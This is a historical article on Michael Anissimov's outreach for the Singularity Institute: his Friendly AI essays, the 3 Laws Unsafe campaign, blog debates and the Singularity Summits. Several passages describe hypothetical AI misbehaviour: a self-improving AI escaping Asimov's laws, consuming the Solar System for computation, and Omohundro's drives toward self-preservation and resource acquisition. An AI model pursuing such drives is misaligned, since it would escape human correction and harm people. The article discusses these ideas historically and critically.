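# Michael Anissimov's media and outreach work for the Singularity Institute

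## From volunteer to Advocacy Director, 2000 to 2005

Michael Anissimov is a writer on future technology who did advocacy and media work for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit that set out to build smarter-than-human AI and make it safe. He started as a volunteer around 2002, became Advocacy Director in 2004 and Media Director in 2009, and left in January 2013. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that same month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over those years he gave talks, wrote the blog Accelerating Future and promoted the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual public conference. His first audiences were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to extend human lifespan, intelligence and other capacities.

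### A nonprofit that came out of mailing lists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). Timelines dates the founding to 27 July, while a blogger's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, posted in November 2005 under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005), dates it to 22 July. The difference hardly matters here, but one later date in Anissimov's career depends on the same copy. The institute stated its purpose in its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

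Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on the Extropy chat list, a transhumanist email forum where both had posted for years. Yudkowsky also had his own Singularitarian list, which dated from March 1999. Another list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), followed in February 2000; its members discussed superintelligent AI and existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent several such lists *The Plan to Singularity*, which he described as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to smarter-than-human intelligence, and invited readers who wanted to help to join him.

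So the institute had an audience before it had an office. According to the Wikipedia copy, its donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists who feared rogue AI more than nuclear or biological weapons. It makes sense that they came first, because a stranger would have needed persuading that machines could outthink people and that anybody should want them to. Subscribers to the Extropy list mostly accepted both points already, so Yudkowsky could go straight to the question of which technology would arrive first and how to survive it. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes AI safety work in general between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, so SIAI was not unusual in this.

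### Singularity, Friendly AI, hard takeoff

Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, sent supporters its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, in May 2004. It defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" (Emerson, 2004). It described AI as the most familiar route, but also counted brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, biological augmentation of the brain, and a detailed brain scan run as a computer emulation. The definition includes no date or rate of progress.

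The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil uses the word differently, to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, as the outcome of exponential trends already under way. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* shows that the institute's own 2006 Summit was promoted with that description. Kurzweil's definition naturally leads people to ask when the Singularity will happen. If the Singularity is instead the making of a particular kind of mind, nearly everything depends on who makes it and what goals it has, and a donation to the people working on that question might change the result. On a personal website, Yudkowsky later described "Accelerating Change" and the "Intelligence Explosion" as rival schools of thought about the Singularity, along with a third, the "Event Horizon", which holds that nobody can see past the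 arrival of greater minds.

Friendly AI was the institute's answer to the question of what goals an AI should have. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, from the point where the systems can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however advanced they later become. He ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, arguing that such methods might work for a while but would fail completely in the long run.

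The possibility of a hard takeoff made this urgent. Anissimov explained the scenario in an essay that PhysicsPost, an account on the website Physics Forums, later reposted. An AI able to do original design work could improve its own design, and each improved version would be better at improving itself. Neurons fire about 200 times a second while processors run at billions of cycles a second, so this process might be very fast by human standards. One AI would be enough to start it, since it could copy itself. Anissimov concluded that the future of humanity might depend on whether the first programmers got the first AI's morality right. The argument depends heavily on speed, because in a slow takeoff people could notice a mistake and correct it, and the first attempt would matter much less.

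### The Yale talk and the new post

Anissimov took this case to the Transvision conference at Yale on 27 to 29 June 2003. According to the announcement, *Transvision conf*, it was the first Transvision that the World Transhumanist Association had sponsored in North America. A Yale bioethics working group co-sponsored it. The association's secretary circulated the programme in April. It introduced Anissimov first as co-director of the Immortality Institute for Infinite Lifespans, a nonprofit that promoted life extension, and second as an SIAI volunteer (Hughes, 2003, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*). Born in 1984, he was studying computer science at the City College of San Francisco. Around this time he also ran online Singularity discussion forums, which Wisdom Portal listed among its resources under a misspelling of his name.

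Most speakers on the programme were philosophers, bioethicists and lawyers with papers on genetic enhancement, cloning, disability or sport. Only a handful, including Yudkowsky, had papers about machines. Anissimov's abstract began with a claim that Kurzweil's readers would have recognised, that exponential trends in nanotechnology, cognitive science and computing would make smarter-than-human intelligence possible by the middle of the century. He planned to review the technologies and their possible consequences, then suggest what transhumanists could do to make a good outcome more likely. That last step reflects the institute's view of the Singularity more than Kurzweil's, in which the trends didn't depend on volunteers.

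The institute announced Anissimov as Advocacy Director on 7 April 2004, according to both the bulletin and Timelines. Emerson described him as one of the more prominent voices in the Singularity community and said he had been an active volunteer for two years. His job was to represent SIAI at key conferences, reach out to communities and individuals, and write material that would carry the institute's mission to a wider audience. The Wikipedia copy describes the role as part-time. Emerson, who had been in his own post for only about a month, referred readers to Anissimov's pages at Accelerating Future for more information about him.

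### What there was to advocate

The bulletin, which Emerson posted to SL4 on 18 May 2004, illustrates the fundraising case Anissimov had to make. Emerson argued that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so increasing it safely would make hard problems, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS, much easier to solve. AI would probably be the first technology to increase intelligence significantly, so a gift to SIAI would go towards solving every humanitarian problem at once. Emerson called this a rare opportunity for "rational philanthropy".

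A question-and-answer item in the bulletin said that SIAI had chosen AI over, say, brain implants because AI was cheaper to start on, a small organisation could make more difference there, and AI would probably arrive sooner anyway. It concluded that one should speed up AI to bring the Singularity closer and work on Friendly AI to keep it safe. SIAI meant to do both. It aimed to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and reason across most domains as people do. Its stated policy was to start no project with a major potential for existential risk until it had a proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity, and Emerson conceded that much of the Friendliness theory was still missing.

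The Institute had little money and few people for its plan to build the first AGI. For March and April 2004, the bulletin listed $8,600 in major and one-time gifts, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five people had signed up for monthly gifts totaling $280. The team that was to build the AGI had two confirmed members. Emerson was also looking for donors to match up to $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and had one $2,000 pledge so far.

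None of this refutes the pitch, since even a small chance of success could justify a donation if the payoff were enormous. But the argument depends on how large that chance was, and for that Emerson had only the institute's own estimate of what a small group could do and its own high opinion of Yudkowsky's unpublished theory. The line about Alzheimer's seems meant for ordinary charitable donors, yet it went out on a mailing list where people already talked about superintelligence for fun, and the job of getting the pitch to anyone else fell to the Advocacy Director.

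### "Implementing Benevolence"

The essay that PhysicsPost reposted shows how Anissimov explained Friendly AI to newcomers. Its first part, "Arrival of AI", makes the case for a hard takeoff, and its second, "Implementing Benevolence", discusses what to do.

He begins by asking the reader to give up what he calls the "Adversarial Attitude", the assumption that every mind is fundamentally selfish and that safety therefore means restraining it. He gives Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of where that attitude leads. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Anissimov objects that these are commands in English, open to misreading and full of human assumptions. *Asimov Laws* (2004), an entry from the Accelerating Future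 site that a blogger copied in May 2004, explains the point better. A word like "harm" seems simple to people because their brains interpret it for them. A programmer would have to build all of that interpretation into a machine before the First Law meant anything to it.

Anissimov wanted to replace the laws with a goal system that does not centre on the AI itself. Evolution produced self-centred minds because each brain sits inside one body and shares its reproductive fate. An AI has no such history, so its designers could centre its goals on benevolence and on respect for what sentient beings want. He also wanted the AI to have no instincts. Every action, including self-preservation, should follow from the top-level goal of benevolence, and the AI should be ready to shut itself off or rewrite itself if that does more good. Finally, it should treat its goals as probabilistic guesses, open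 to correction as evidence comes in. He thought training by reward and punishment alone would be too coarse and might leave errors that nobody could undo.

Hardly any of this is original, and it wasn't meant to be. *Creating Friendly AI* has a section on selfishness as an evolved trait and another called "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude". Anissimov condensed the near-book-length treatise into a few paragraphs and ended with an appeal for money and volunteers. Condensing it introduced some problems. Yudkowsky had specified that "Friendly" described outward behaviour and did not imply copying human friendship instincts. Anissimov wrote that the first AI "will need to be a good person", though a few sentences later he warned against excess anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky also had a stronger reason for uncertain goals, which was that a well-made Friendly AI should do the right thing even if a programmer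 has described it wrongly. Anissimov's reason was that the AI's presence should not annoy or disturb anyone, which is a much smaller concern.

In his essay, Anissimov called for an AI that grasps the spirit of morality as well as the letter, but he wrote almost nothing about how to build one. This was his largest omission from Yudkowsky's treatise, much of which is about that problem. Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI told to solve a mathematical problem might convert the whole Solar System into computing hardware and kill everyone in the process. He replied that people recognise this outcome as unfriendly because they have complex machinery for judging such things, and that an AI which fully understood that machinery might recognise it too. Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes *Creating Friendly AI*.

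The essay's original date is uncertain because the repost is undated. Anissimov used vocabulary from *Creating Friendly AI*, which first came out in a preliminary version in April 2001, so he probably wrote the essay after that. He also referred to a computer capable of 75 trillion operations per second as still in the future. That speed was a common estimate for the human brain, though he thought it too high, and the fastest supercomputers passed it around 2005. A date between 2001 and 2004 fits both clues.

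### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The film *I, Robot*, which borrowed its title and the Three Laws from Asimov, then gave the institute an opportunity. It was due out on 16 July 2004, and in the May bulletin Emerson announced a website to go with it. He asked for designers, writers, and promoters who could raise the site's ranking in searches related to the film.

Members of the Extropy list were discussing the plan by 10 May. One of them, Mike Lorrey, argued that an AI might escape the laws by deciding that it was no longer a robot but a god. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, answered that this loophole was easy to close by having the law refer to "this unit", which would bind the machine whatever it thought it was. But Tymes accepted the general case against the laws, and noted that many of Asimov's stories are about ways round them. In some, robots infer a "Zeroth Law"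 that puts humanity above any individual, and then harm individuals in its name. Transhumanists could already find flaws in the laws without the campaign's help, so it had to reach people who were going to see the film.

The press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), followed on 15 July. Emerson wrote that many people took the Three Laws seriously as a guide for future AI, called the constraints shown in the film "extremely dangerous", and presented the institute's own research as the alternative. The site would have articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. On the day the film opened, Boing Boing, a popular blog, ran an item that used the text of Emerson's announcement. The Wikipedia copy, *Yudkowsky*, describes the site as successful and widely discussed, and adds that the technology site Slashdot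 linked to it. Neither source gives visitor numbers. The campaign got links from sites with large readerships, but it is unclear whether it changed anyone's mind about robot ethics.

Anissimov's only documented contribution is a quotation in the press release. As Advocacy Director, he called for more considerate thinkers to join the debate on AI ethics, admitted that AI had a "dubious history of false starts", and predicted that growing computing power and knowledge of the brain would very likely produce it anyway. He didn't mention the Three Laws. He may well have done more, since writing for a wider audience was one of his duties and the Accelerating Future site already had an entry attacking Asimov. But Emerson named none of the site's authors, and his announcements don't support crediting Anissimov with the campaign.

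In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. Anissimov followed that August, moving to Santa Clara to work for SIAI full-time. The only evidence for the full-time job is the Wikipedia copy. It dates from within three months of the hire, which makes it more credible, but Timelines has no entry for the hire. After the 2004 appointment, the next staff entry for Anissimov in Timelines is for his media post in early 2009, with a note that it isn't clear whether he had left in between.

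## The Accelerating Future blog and its case to transhumanists, 2006 to 2009

Whatever post Anissimov held at the institute between 2005 and 2009, he spent most of those years writing in public. *Michael Anissimov guest blogging in June* (2009), a profile by George Dvorsky on the blog Sentient Developments, dates the start of Anissimov's own blog, Accelerating Future, to 2006. Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist, had met him at the Yale conference. Emerson was already sending readers to Anissimov's pages at Accelerating Future in 2004, so 2006 is probably when the site changed from a collection of essays to a blog. The blog mainly covered AI, intelligence enhancement, extinction risk, transhumanism and molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build objects molecule by molecule), but also life extension.

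Accelerating Future was Anissimov's personal site, and SIAI had its own blog. But from early 2009 he was also the institute's Media Director, as well as a fundraiser for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The host of the C-Realm podcast introduced him as both media director and keeper of the blog. Most readers probably didn't distinguish the two roles, and Anissimov made them harder to separate by including SIAI in an August 2009 list of those leading the way towards transhumanist goals.

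### From cyborg lists to superintelligence

Some of Anissimov's writing was light reading. *Top Ten Cybernetic Upgrades Everyone Will Want*, a list on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, predicted which enhancements people would adopt by 2050. One was immunity to disease through artificial antibodies, made of tough polymers or even diamond, that would signal to each other with pulses of sound. *Top 10 Transhumanist Technologies*, which ran on Accelerating Future, opened with aims that hardly anyone would dispute, such as eliminating disease and making good products cheap enough for the world's poorest. It then moved on to ideas like cryonics, the preservation of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them. That list reached people outside the movement when a blogger at the economics site Econlib quoted the Lifeboat Foundation's copy, crediting the foundation and not Anissimov.

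Anissimov made his more serious argument in a February 2009 post, which Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* quoted at length. Kurzweil had just announced a "Singularity University", and critics were attacking the whole idea of a Singularity. Anissimov answered that the word covered three different ideas and had lost its usefulness. He took this division from Yudkowsky (2007), published on the institute's blog. The three ideas were "Accelerating Change", the school closest to Kurzweil; the "Event Horizon"; and the "Intelligence Explosion", in which minds that can improve themselves keep getting better at doing so.

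Anissimov sided with the last two. He didn't care whether technology in general was speeding up or slowing down. He judged a technology mainly by whether it helped to create superintelligence, and whether that superintelligence would be friendly. "The rest is just decoration," he wrote. He also thought people were wrong to assume that losing their place as the most powerful beings on Earth must mean subjugation. He attributed that fear to thousands of years of tribes killing each other, and argued that a designed mind need not have an evolved psychology. If somebody did build a selfish one, he thought humanity would probably be gone before it noticed, without the long war found in science fiction.

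This was useful for advocacy because it let SIAI keep its claims about AI while Kurzweil took the criticism for the exponential curves. But it left Anissimov with a very strong claim about everything else. One Futurismic reader asked whether anti-ageing treatments or a cure for AIDS had no relevance to humanity's future. Another replied that longer lives would also contribute to superintelligence. That defence weakens the claim too much, because if living longer counts as a contribution, so does nearly everything, and almost nothing can be called decoration.

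The intelligence explosion itself also drew an objection. In *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009), a blogger argued that pure thought plays a small part in technical progress. Einstein may have arrived at relativity by thinking, but Darwin needed years of observation and Faraday had to tinker with equipment. The writer Kevin Kelly had called the opposite belief "thinkism", and Anissimov later replied to Kelly in *Think Twice*.

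He gave a partial answer by the end of 2009 in *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, part of a series that he and Roko Mijic wrote for the magazine GOOD. Researchers in Lausanne had found that people can get better at certain perceptual tasks, such as spotting anomalies in medical images, by imagining the images as well as by looking at them. Anissimov suggested that an AI might likewise need only a certain amount of data in a field before it could make large gains by internal simulation. The finding is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, because improving a skill is very different from discovering a fact about the world that nobody has yet observed.

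The rest of the GOOD article presented the optimistic half of the case for Friendly AI. Anissimov assumed that programmers had already solved the "extremely difficult problems" of building a general intelligence and making it friendly, then asked what people would gain. Once the software existed, anyone with enough hardware could run many copies at high speed. He expected explosive economic growth and, with automated manufacturing, a Western standard of living or better for the whole planet. He was less sure that human wisdom would keep up. Readers who knew only this article could easily have missed how much its predictions depended on the opening assumption.

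### Selective development against relinquishment

According to Dvorsky's profile, Anissimov shared the fears of Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in the *Wired* article "Why the future doesn't need us" that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might destroy humanity. Joy favoured relinquishment, an agreement to give up the most dangerous lines of research, but Anissimov considered this infeasible. He instead proposed selective development, which meant speeding up beneficial technologies, especially intelligence enhancement and Friendly AI, and using their problem-solving power against the dangers of other technologies.

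This strategy can work only if some coming technologies are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, bans on them fail, and deliberate effort can change the order in which technologies arrive. Friendly AI must also be able to contain the other dangers, and it must exist before they get out of hand.

Dvorsky didn't record why Anissimov thought bans would fail, but Nick Tarleton, who held similar views, gave the usual reason in a comment on Amor Mundi's *Still More on Superlativity* (2007). He argued that once a few skilled people can build a very useful technology with resources that are easy to get, somebody very probably will. He thought a ban might hold for years on technologies that need the resources of a state or a huge corporation. The Lifeboat Foundation, for which Anissimov raised money, was less categorical than he was. According to its *FAQ*, relinquishment might be feasible in some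 situations, and a temporary or partial ban would help selective development by giving the protective technologies more time.

The academic version of the idea combines holding back dangerous technologies with accelerating those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024) gives this definition in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes a similar but much older approach among the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking a city impractical. They also tried to talk rulers out of attacking, which is closer to Joy's position. Anissimov's version, at least as Dvorsky reported it, relied almost entirely on acceleration.

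That depends heavily on timing, the weakest premise. In 2004 SIAI had two confirmed members for its AGI team, and much of its theory of Friendliness was missing. In 2009 Anissimov wrote that superintelligence "could take decades, or possibly longer", in a post excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*. Yet in his list of cybernetic upgrades he predicted artificial antibodies within 20 to 40 years, and anyone who can build those has much of the nanotechnology he was worried about. By his own dates, dangerous nanotechnology could easily arrive before superintelligence.

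It is also unclear how far money and volunteers could have sped up work on Friendly AI. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Carrico quoted in the same month as Amor Mundi's *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), thought that AGI needed conceptual breakthroughs whose nature and timing nobody could predict. Funding can speed up engineering when people know what to build, but it is a less reliable way to get a missing idea. AI is also on the list of dangers, and careless builders can use any general advance in machine intelligence without working to make their systems friendly.

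Even if Friendly AI arrived first, it would still have to turn its intelligence into vaccines, detectors and defences. If the critics of thinkism are right, that would take laboratories, factories and time. A hard takeoff would shorten the wait, so selective development relies on this most disputed part of SIAI's argument to explain both why AI is so dangerous and how it could rescue people from every other danger.

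Anissimov could reply that he didn't need good odds. If bans are hopeless and no other defence would be adequate, a small chance of Friendly AI in time is still the best chance available. I think that reply is valid, but it depends on bans being hopeless, which neither he nor Dvorsky had shown.

### Carrico and "superlative" technology talk

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, thought the whole discussion was a mistake. He and Anissimov had been arguing for a long time when he posted *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* in September 2007. Anissimov took "superlative" to mean a belief that technology can cause extreme, sweeping change, and found it odd that Carrico spent so much time around people who held that belief if he did not share it. Carrico replied that he expected sweeping change too. He objected to a focus on an idealised far future at the expense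 of present problems, a tendency to place formerly religious hopes in technology, and an invitation to identify with one particular future instead of deliberating about it.

Carrico's main worry was political. Anissimov had written that poverty, neglected disease and militarism would need a combination of political and technological solutions. Carrico answered that the technical means to end poverty already existed, and that the obstacles were greed, short-sightedness and entrenched power, which a new machine would not remove. A commenter gave the example of nanotechnology enthusiasts who would pave deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate the sea. The commenter pointed out that access to water is largely a matter of politics and economics, and that the scheme ignores its effects on the desert and the ocean. Carrico's point is strong for poverty but weaker for neglected diseases,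 because researchers often still have to find the medicine.

In October 2007, Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* matched three transhumanist hopes to the traditional attributes of God. It paired superintelligence with omniscience, greatly extended lives and capacities with omnipotence, and superabundance with perfect benevolence. It argued that people could not achieve the divine attributes, so transhumanists made them sound possible by borrowing from ordinary science, medicine and public investment.

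Tarleton had already given the best answer to this kind of comparison in his comment on Carrico's September post. He allowed that claims that sound religious are often false, but said "reality is under no obligation" to follow that rule. Whether a small group could build an AGI powerful enough to give it an advantage over the rest of the world was largely a technical question, and Carrico kept declining to answer it. Carrico compared such questions to monks calculating how many angels fit on a pinhead. The debate might be ingenious, he argued, but outsiders could judge it without joining in. He cared about the talk's present effects, and thought it encouraged elitism and distracted people from democratic decisions.

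Carrico and Tarleton were partly addressing different questions. Tarleton could be right about the technical prospects of superintelligence even if Carrico was right about the politics of superlative talk and many believers were behaving like a sect. But anyone deciding how much attention to give AI needs some estimate of how likely superintelligence is, and Carrico's analysis of the believers doesn't provide one. Jones came closer when he remarked that few informed people outside transhumanist circles found the full vision of molecular manufacturing plausible.

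Some defenders conceded a good deal. A commenter on Amor Mundi called "Utilitarian" agreed that "immortality" was not literally achievable, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, and that several prominent transhumanists had been overconfident for years. The commenter still thought that reducing existential risk outweighed most near-term causes, and that SIAI had a substantial chance of achieving its mission only if it attracted much of the world's best relevant talent. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, accepted that superlative thinking was harmful but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

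In August 2009 Anissimov declared that he openly embraced all three parts of Carrico's mocking phrase "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance". Superlongevity would come from repairing the molecular damage of ageing faster than it built up, and superabundance from programmable machines that copied themselves out of common materials. He called success "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing and avoided blowing itself up or falling under a global fundamentalist dictatorship.

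Carrico's rebuttal, *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009), argued that if Anissimov only meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, nearly everyone already agreed and nobody needed a movement for it, and that if he meant something else, he was borrowing the credibility of real research for an article of faith. This leaves out a middle position. A person can support ordinary medicine and still want much more money spent on ageing itself, which is a definite proposal that funders can accept or reject. Anissimov hurt his case more by using the word "inevitable", which sounded like the faith Carrico was describing and was hard to reconcile with the blog's message that the outcome depended on what people chose to build. He also wrote that the first step to making advances available to everyone was to make them available to someone. This skips the question of who gets them and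 when, which Carrico had been asking since 2007.

### Allies, guest posts and readers

These arguments took place among a small set of connected organisations. Anissimov often wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which favoured cautious use of human enhancement and fair sharing of its benefits. The IEET also published Carrico, including his answer to a "Defense of Superlativity" by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, so its readers could read both sides. Dvorsky, who described his views of the future as closely aligned with Anissimov's, had him guest blog for a month in June 2009 at Sentient Developments, where most readers already knew the subject.

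In a reply to the blog, a writer for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, said that Anissimov had made some reasonable points about nanofactories but had oversimplified the institute's position. The New Atlantis, a journal more sceptical of transhumanism, also replied to him. On a mailing list about peer-to-peer projects, a reader who had worked in an AI laboratory and remained sceptical of the field wrote in *trashing transhumanism* that people like Anissimov were "asking great questions", and deeply disagreed with most of Carrico's arguments. The P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* sided with Carrico, despite what it called his harsh style.

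Accelerating Future's readership is harder to estimate because the figures come from Anissimov's biographies. The biography in Dvorsky's profile gives over 5 million visits by May 2009. Thirteen months later, *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (Socrates, 2010) repeated much of the same text but raised the number to over 6 million. Taken at face value, the extra million is about 77,000 visits a month, compared with at least 120,000 a month for the first 5 million since 2006. Traffic may have fallen, or the later biography may have been out of date. Posts that reached the front pages of Digg and Reddit, where users vote on links, may also have brought in many early visitors who never came back. However, both totals are rounded down, so the true increase could have been anywhere from close to nothing to close to 2 million.

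According to an undated later biography at World Transformed, the blog had over 100,000 "monthly uniques", a measure of visitors rather than visits. Someone who opens a blog on ten days in a month makes ten visits but counts as one unique visitor, so 100,000 unique visitors must have made at least 100,000 visits and probably more. The later figure therefore suggests a larger audience than the 77,000 visits do, but not necessarily 100,000 people, since the software can count one reader with two computers as two. Adding up the monthly figures would not give a yearly readership, because it would count regular readers more than once.

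## Promoting the Singularity Summits and dealing with the press, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Summit presented SIAI to scientists, investors and reporters who, unlike most readers of Accelerating Future, had not gone looking for the blog's subject. From 2008 the Summit also brought in money.

### From Stanford to New York

In February 2006 the institute finished a $200,000 fundraising drive, half of it matching money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who also advised SIAI. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's copy of a later version of the institute's Wikipedia article, SIAI planned to spend the money on full-time staff, another research fellow and the first Summit. Thiel, Kurzweil's website and two Stanford programmes co-sponsored the Summit, which took place at Stanford that May.

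MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists a mixed programme of talks from the start. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil on whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. But the environmental writer Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough", and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried "to muse rationally" about the singularity scenario.

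The second Summit, in September 2007, drew about 600 people to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. In 2008 it moved to San Jose, where Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, spoke and Kurzweil debated the science writer John Horgan. The 2009 Summit, held on 3 and 4 October at the 92nd Street Y in New York, was the first on the East Coast. David Orban put the attendance at over 800 and counted more than 30 talks and panels, in a review reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Ross, 2009). Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine Reason estimated about 900 people, in a report quoted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009). A blogger for Discover thought the largest group were technically minded non-specialists, with substantial minorities of specialists and people with no technical background.

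The Summit returned to San Francisco in 2010, New York in 2011 and San Francisco again in 2012. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year. The 2012 speakers included the well-known psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker.

### Friendly AI among the virtual babies

At least some of SIAI's own message reached the public through the press. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, told Reason's readers in the second paragraph that the institute's chief goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. He also described Yudkowsky's three schools of thought about the Singularity.

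Readers also learned that Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, expected AIs within ten years and quite likely within five. He asked the audience to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 PhD scientists working day and night on ageing. Ben Goertzel wanted to release AI "babies" into the virtual world Second Life, where players could teach them. Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, questioned how general the acceleration was. Google's search engine had already far surpassed what a 1986 novel imagined for 1,500 years in the future, but the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and life expectancy showed no acceleration either.

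Some talks dealt directly with safety. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. Bailey thought that, if Omohundro was right, there were good reasons to doubt that such an AI would be friendly to people competing with it for resources. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, suggested giving AIs something like a conscience instead of fixed rules, which a clever enough AI could rewrite.

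Bailey reached a conclusion close to Anissimov's case for selective development. James Hughes of the IEET had suggested that perhaps only governments should own dangerous AIs, as they do nuclear weapons. Bailey didn't trust governments with them, and doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building AIs in secret. If no one could, he wrote, "we should all hope for and support the Singularity Institute's efforts". Like Anissimov's argument, this doesn't show that a small nonprofit could build a friendly AI first, even if bans fail. Still, it was about as good as any publicity the institute could have hoped for from a reporter.

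Bailey was probably easier to win over than most. He had written a book defending the biotechnology revolution, and Reason's readers were used to arguments against government control. He also described the coming AI as a product of "exponentially accelerating information technology", which linked the institute's mission to Kurzweil's exponential curves. Less than two years later, Anissimov used his blog to try to separate the two.

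### Whose conference was it?

According to Anissimov's biography at World Transformed, he "co-created the concept" for the Summit in 2005, at age 21. MIRI says that it founded the Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel. Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher who spoke in 2008, praised that year's organisers, "most notably" Tyler Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis (Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*). Anissimov co-organised the Summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a page by him, Grognor and PeerInfinity on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that SIAI helped to found.

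These accounts can be reconciled. Anissimov could have suggested the conference in 2005 without having any role in organizing the 2008 one. The 2005 date is plausible because SIAI was raising money for the event by February 2006, so somebody had presumably thought of it the year before. MIRI's version credits the institution with the idea, which doesn't rule out Anissimov as the person there who first had it.

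But the only evidence that he helped create the concept is a speaker biography, which the speaker normally supplies or approves. It doesn't name the other creators or describe what Anissimov contributed. He might have proposed the whole event, or only been present when Emerson proposed it.

Modha's thanks are better evidence for 2008, because as a speaker he would have dealt with the organisers, and he had no stake in who got the credit. He wrote "most notably", so there may have been helpers he didn't name. Anissimov may have helped that year, but he is unlikely to have been a leading organiser. Modha wrote nothing about 2006 or 2007.

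Anissimov is the first contributor to the wiki page, so its dates are not independent of him. Still, an entry written to inflate his role would probably have dated it from 2006. The dates also fit with his becoming Media Director in 2009. It is unclear what he did as a co-organiser, and MIRI's list of talks for all seven years includes none by him. The safest reading is that he had some part in running the last four Summits and may have had a part in the original idea.

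### The Media Director

Michael Vassar took over as president of the institute around the time Anissimov got the post. Vassar, who had a business degree and had founded an online music licensing company, asked volunteers, donors and researchers to contact him instead of Emerson. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself*, he promised to build on successes such as the Summit and to publish more research. Vassar had taken part in the SL4 list and the Transvision conferences. He sent readers who wanted more of his writing to an archive that Anissimov kept, so the two men already knew each other's work.

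As Media Director, Anissimov handled press releases, wrote for the institute's blog, gave interviews, put the 2009 talks online and wrote answers to ten questions from Popular Science magazine. He also did work largely unrelated to the media, including a paper on AI forecasting he wrote with Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Tom McCabe and Rolf Nelson, which was presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009. Its title called for a move "from storytelling" to probability distributions.

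He shared the publicity work with others. When the Singularity Institute (2009) announced the New York Summit in July, it listed Vassar and his telephone number as the contact. Tom McCabe, one of Anissimov's co-authors, posted the announcement on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, though Anissimov was a fundraiser for that foundation. McCabe also promoted the 2010 Summit there.

The wording of the 2009 announcement is odd for an organisation with SIAI's views. It described the Summit as "devoted to the better understanding of increasing intelligence and accelerating change" and the institute as a body that studied the benefits and risks of advanced technologies, but did not mention Friendly AI. Its list of eight selected speakers began with Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers, and left out Yudkowsky and Salamon, who both gave talks on the institute's behalf.

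This made commercial sense because Kurzweil sold tickets. But if Anissimov wrote the announcement, he was advertising the school of thought he had dismissed on his blog five months earlier. If Vassar or somebody else wrote it, Anissimov wasn't responsible for the institute's main press release of the year, even though he was its Media Director.

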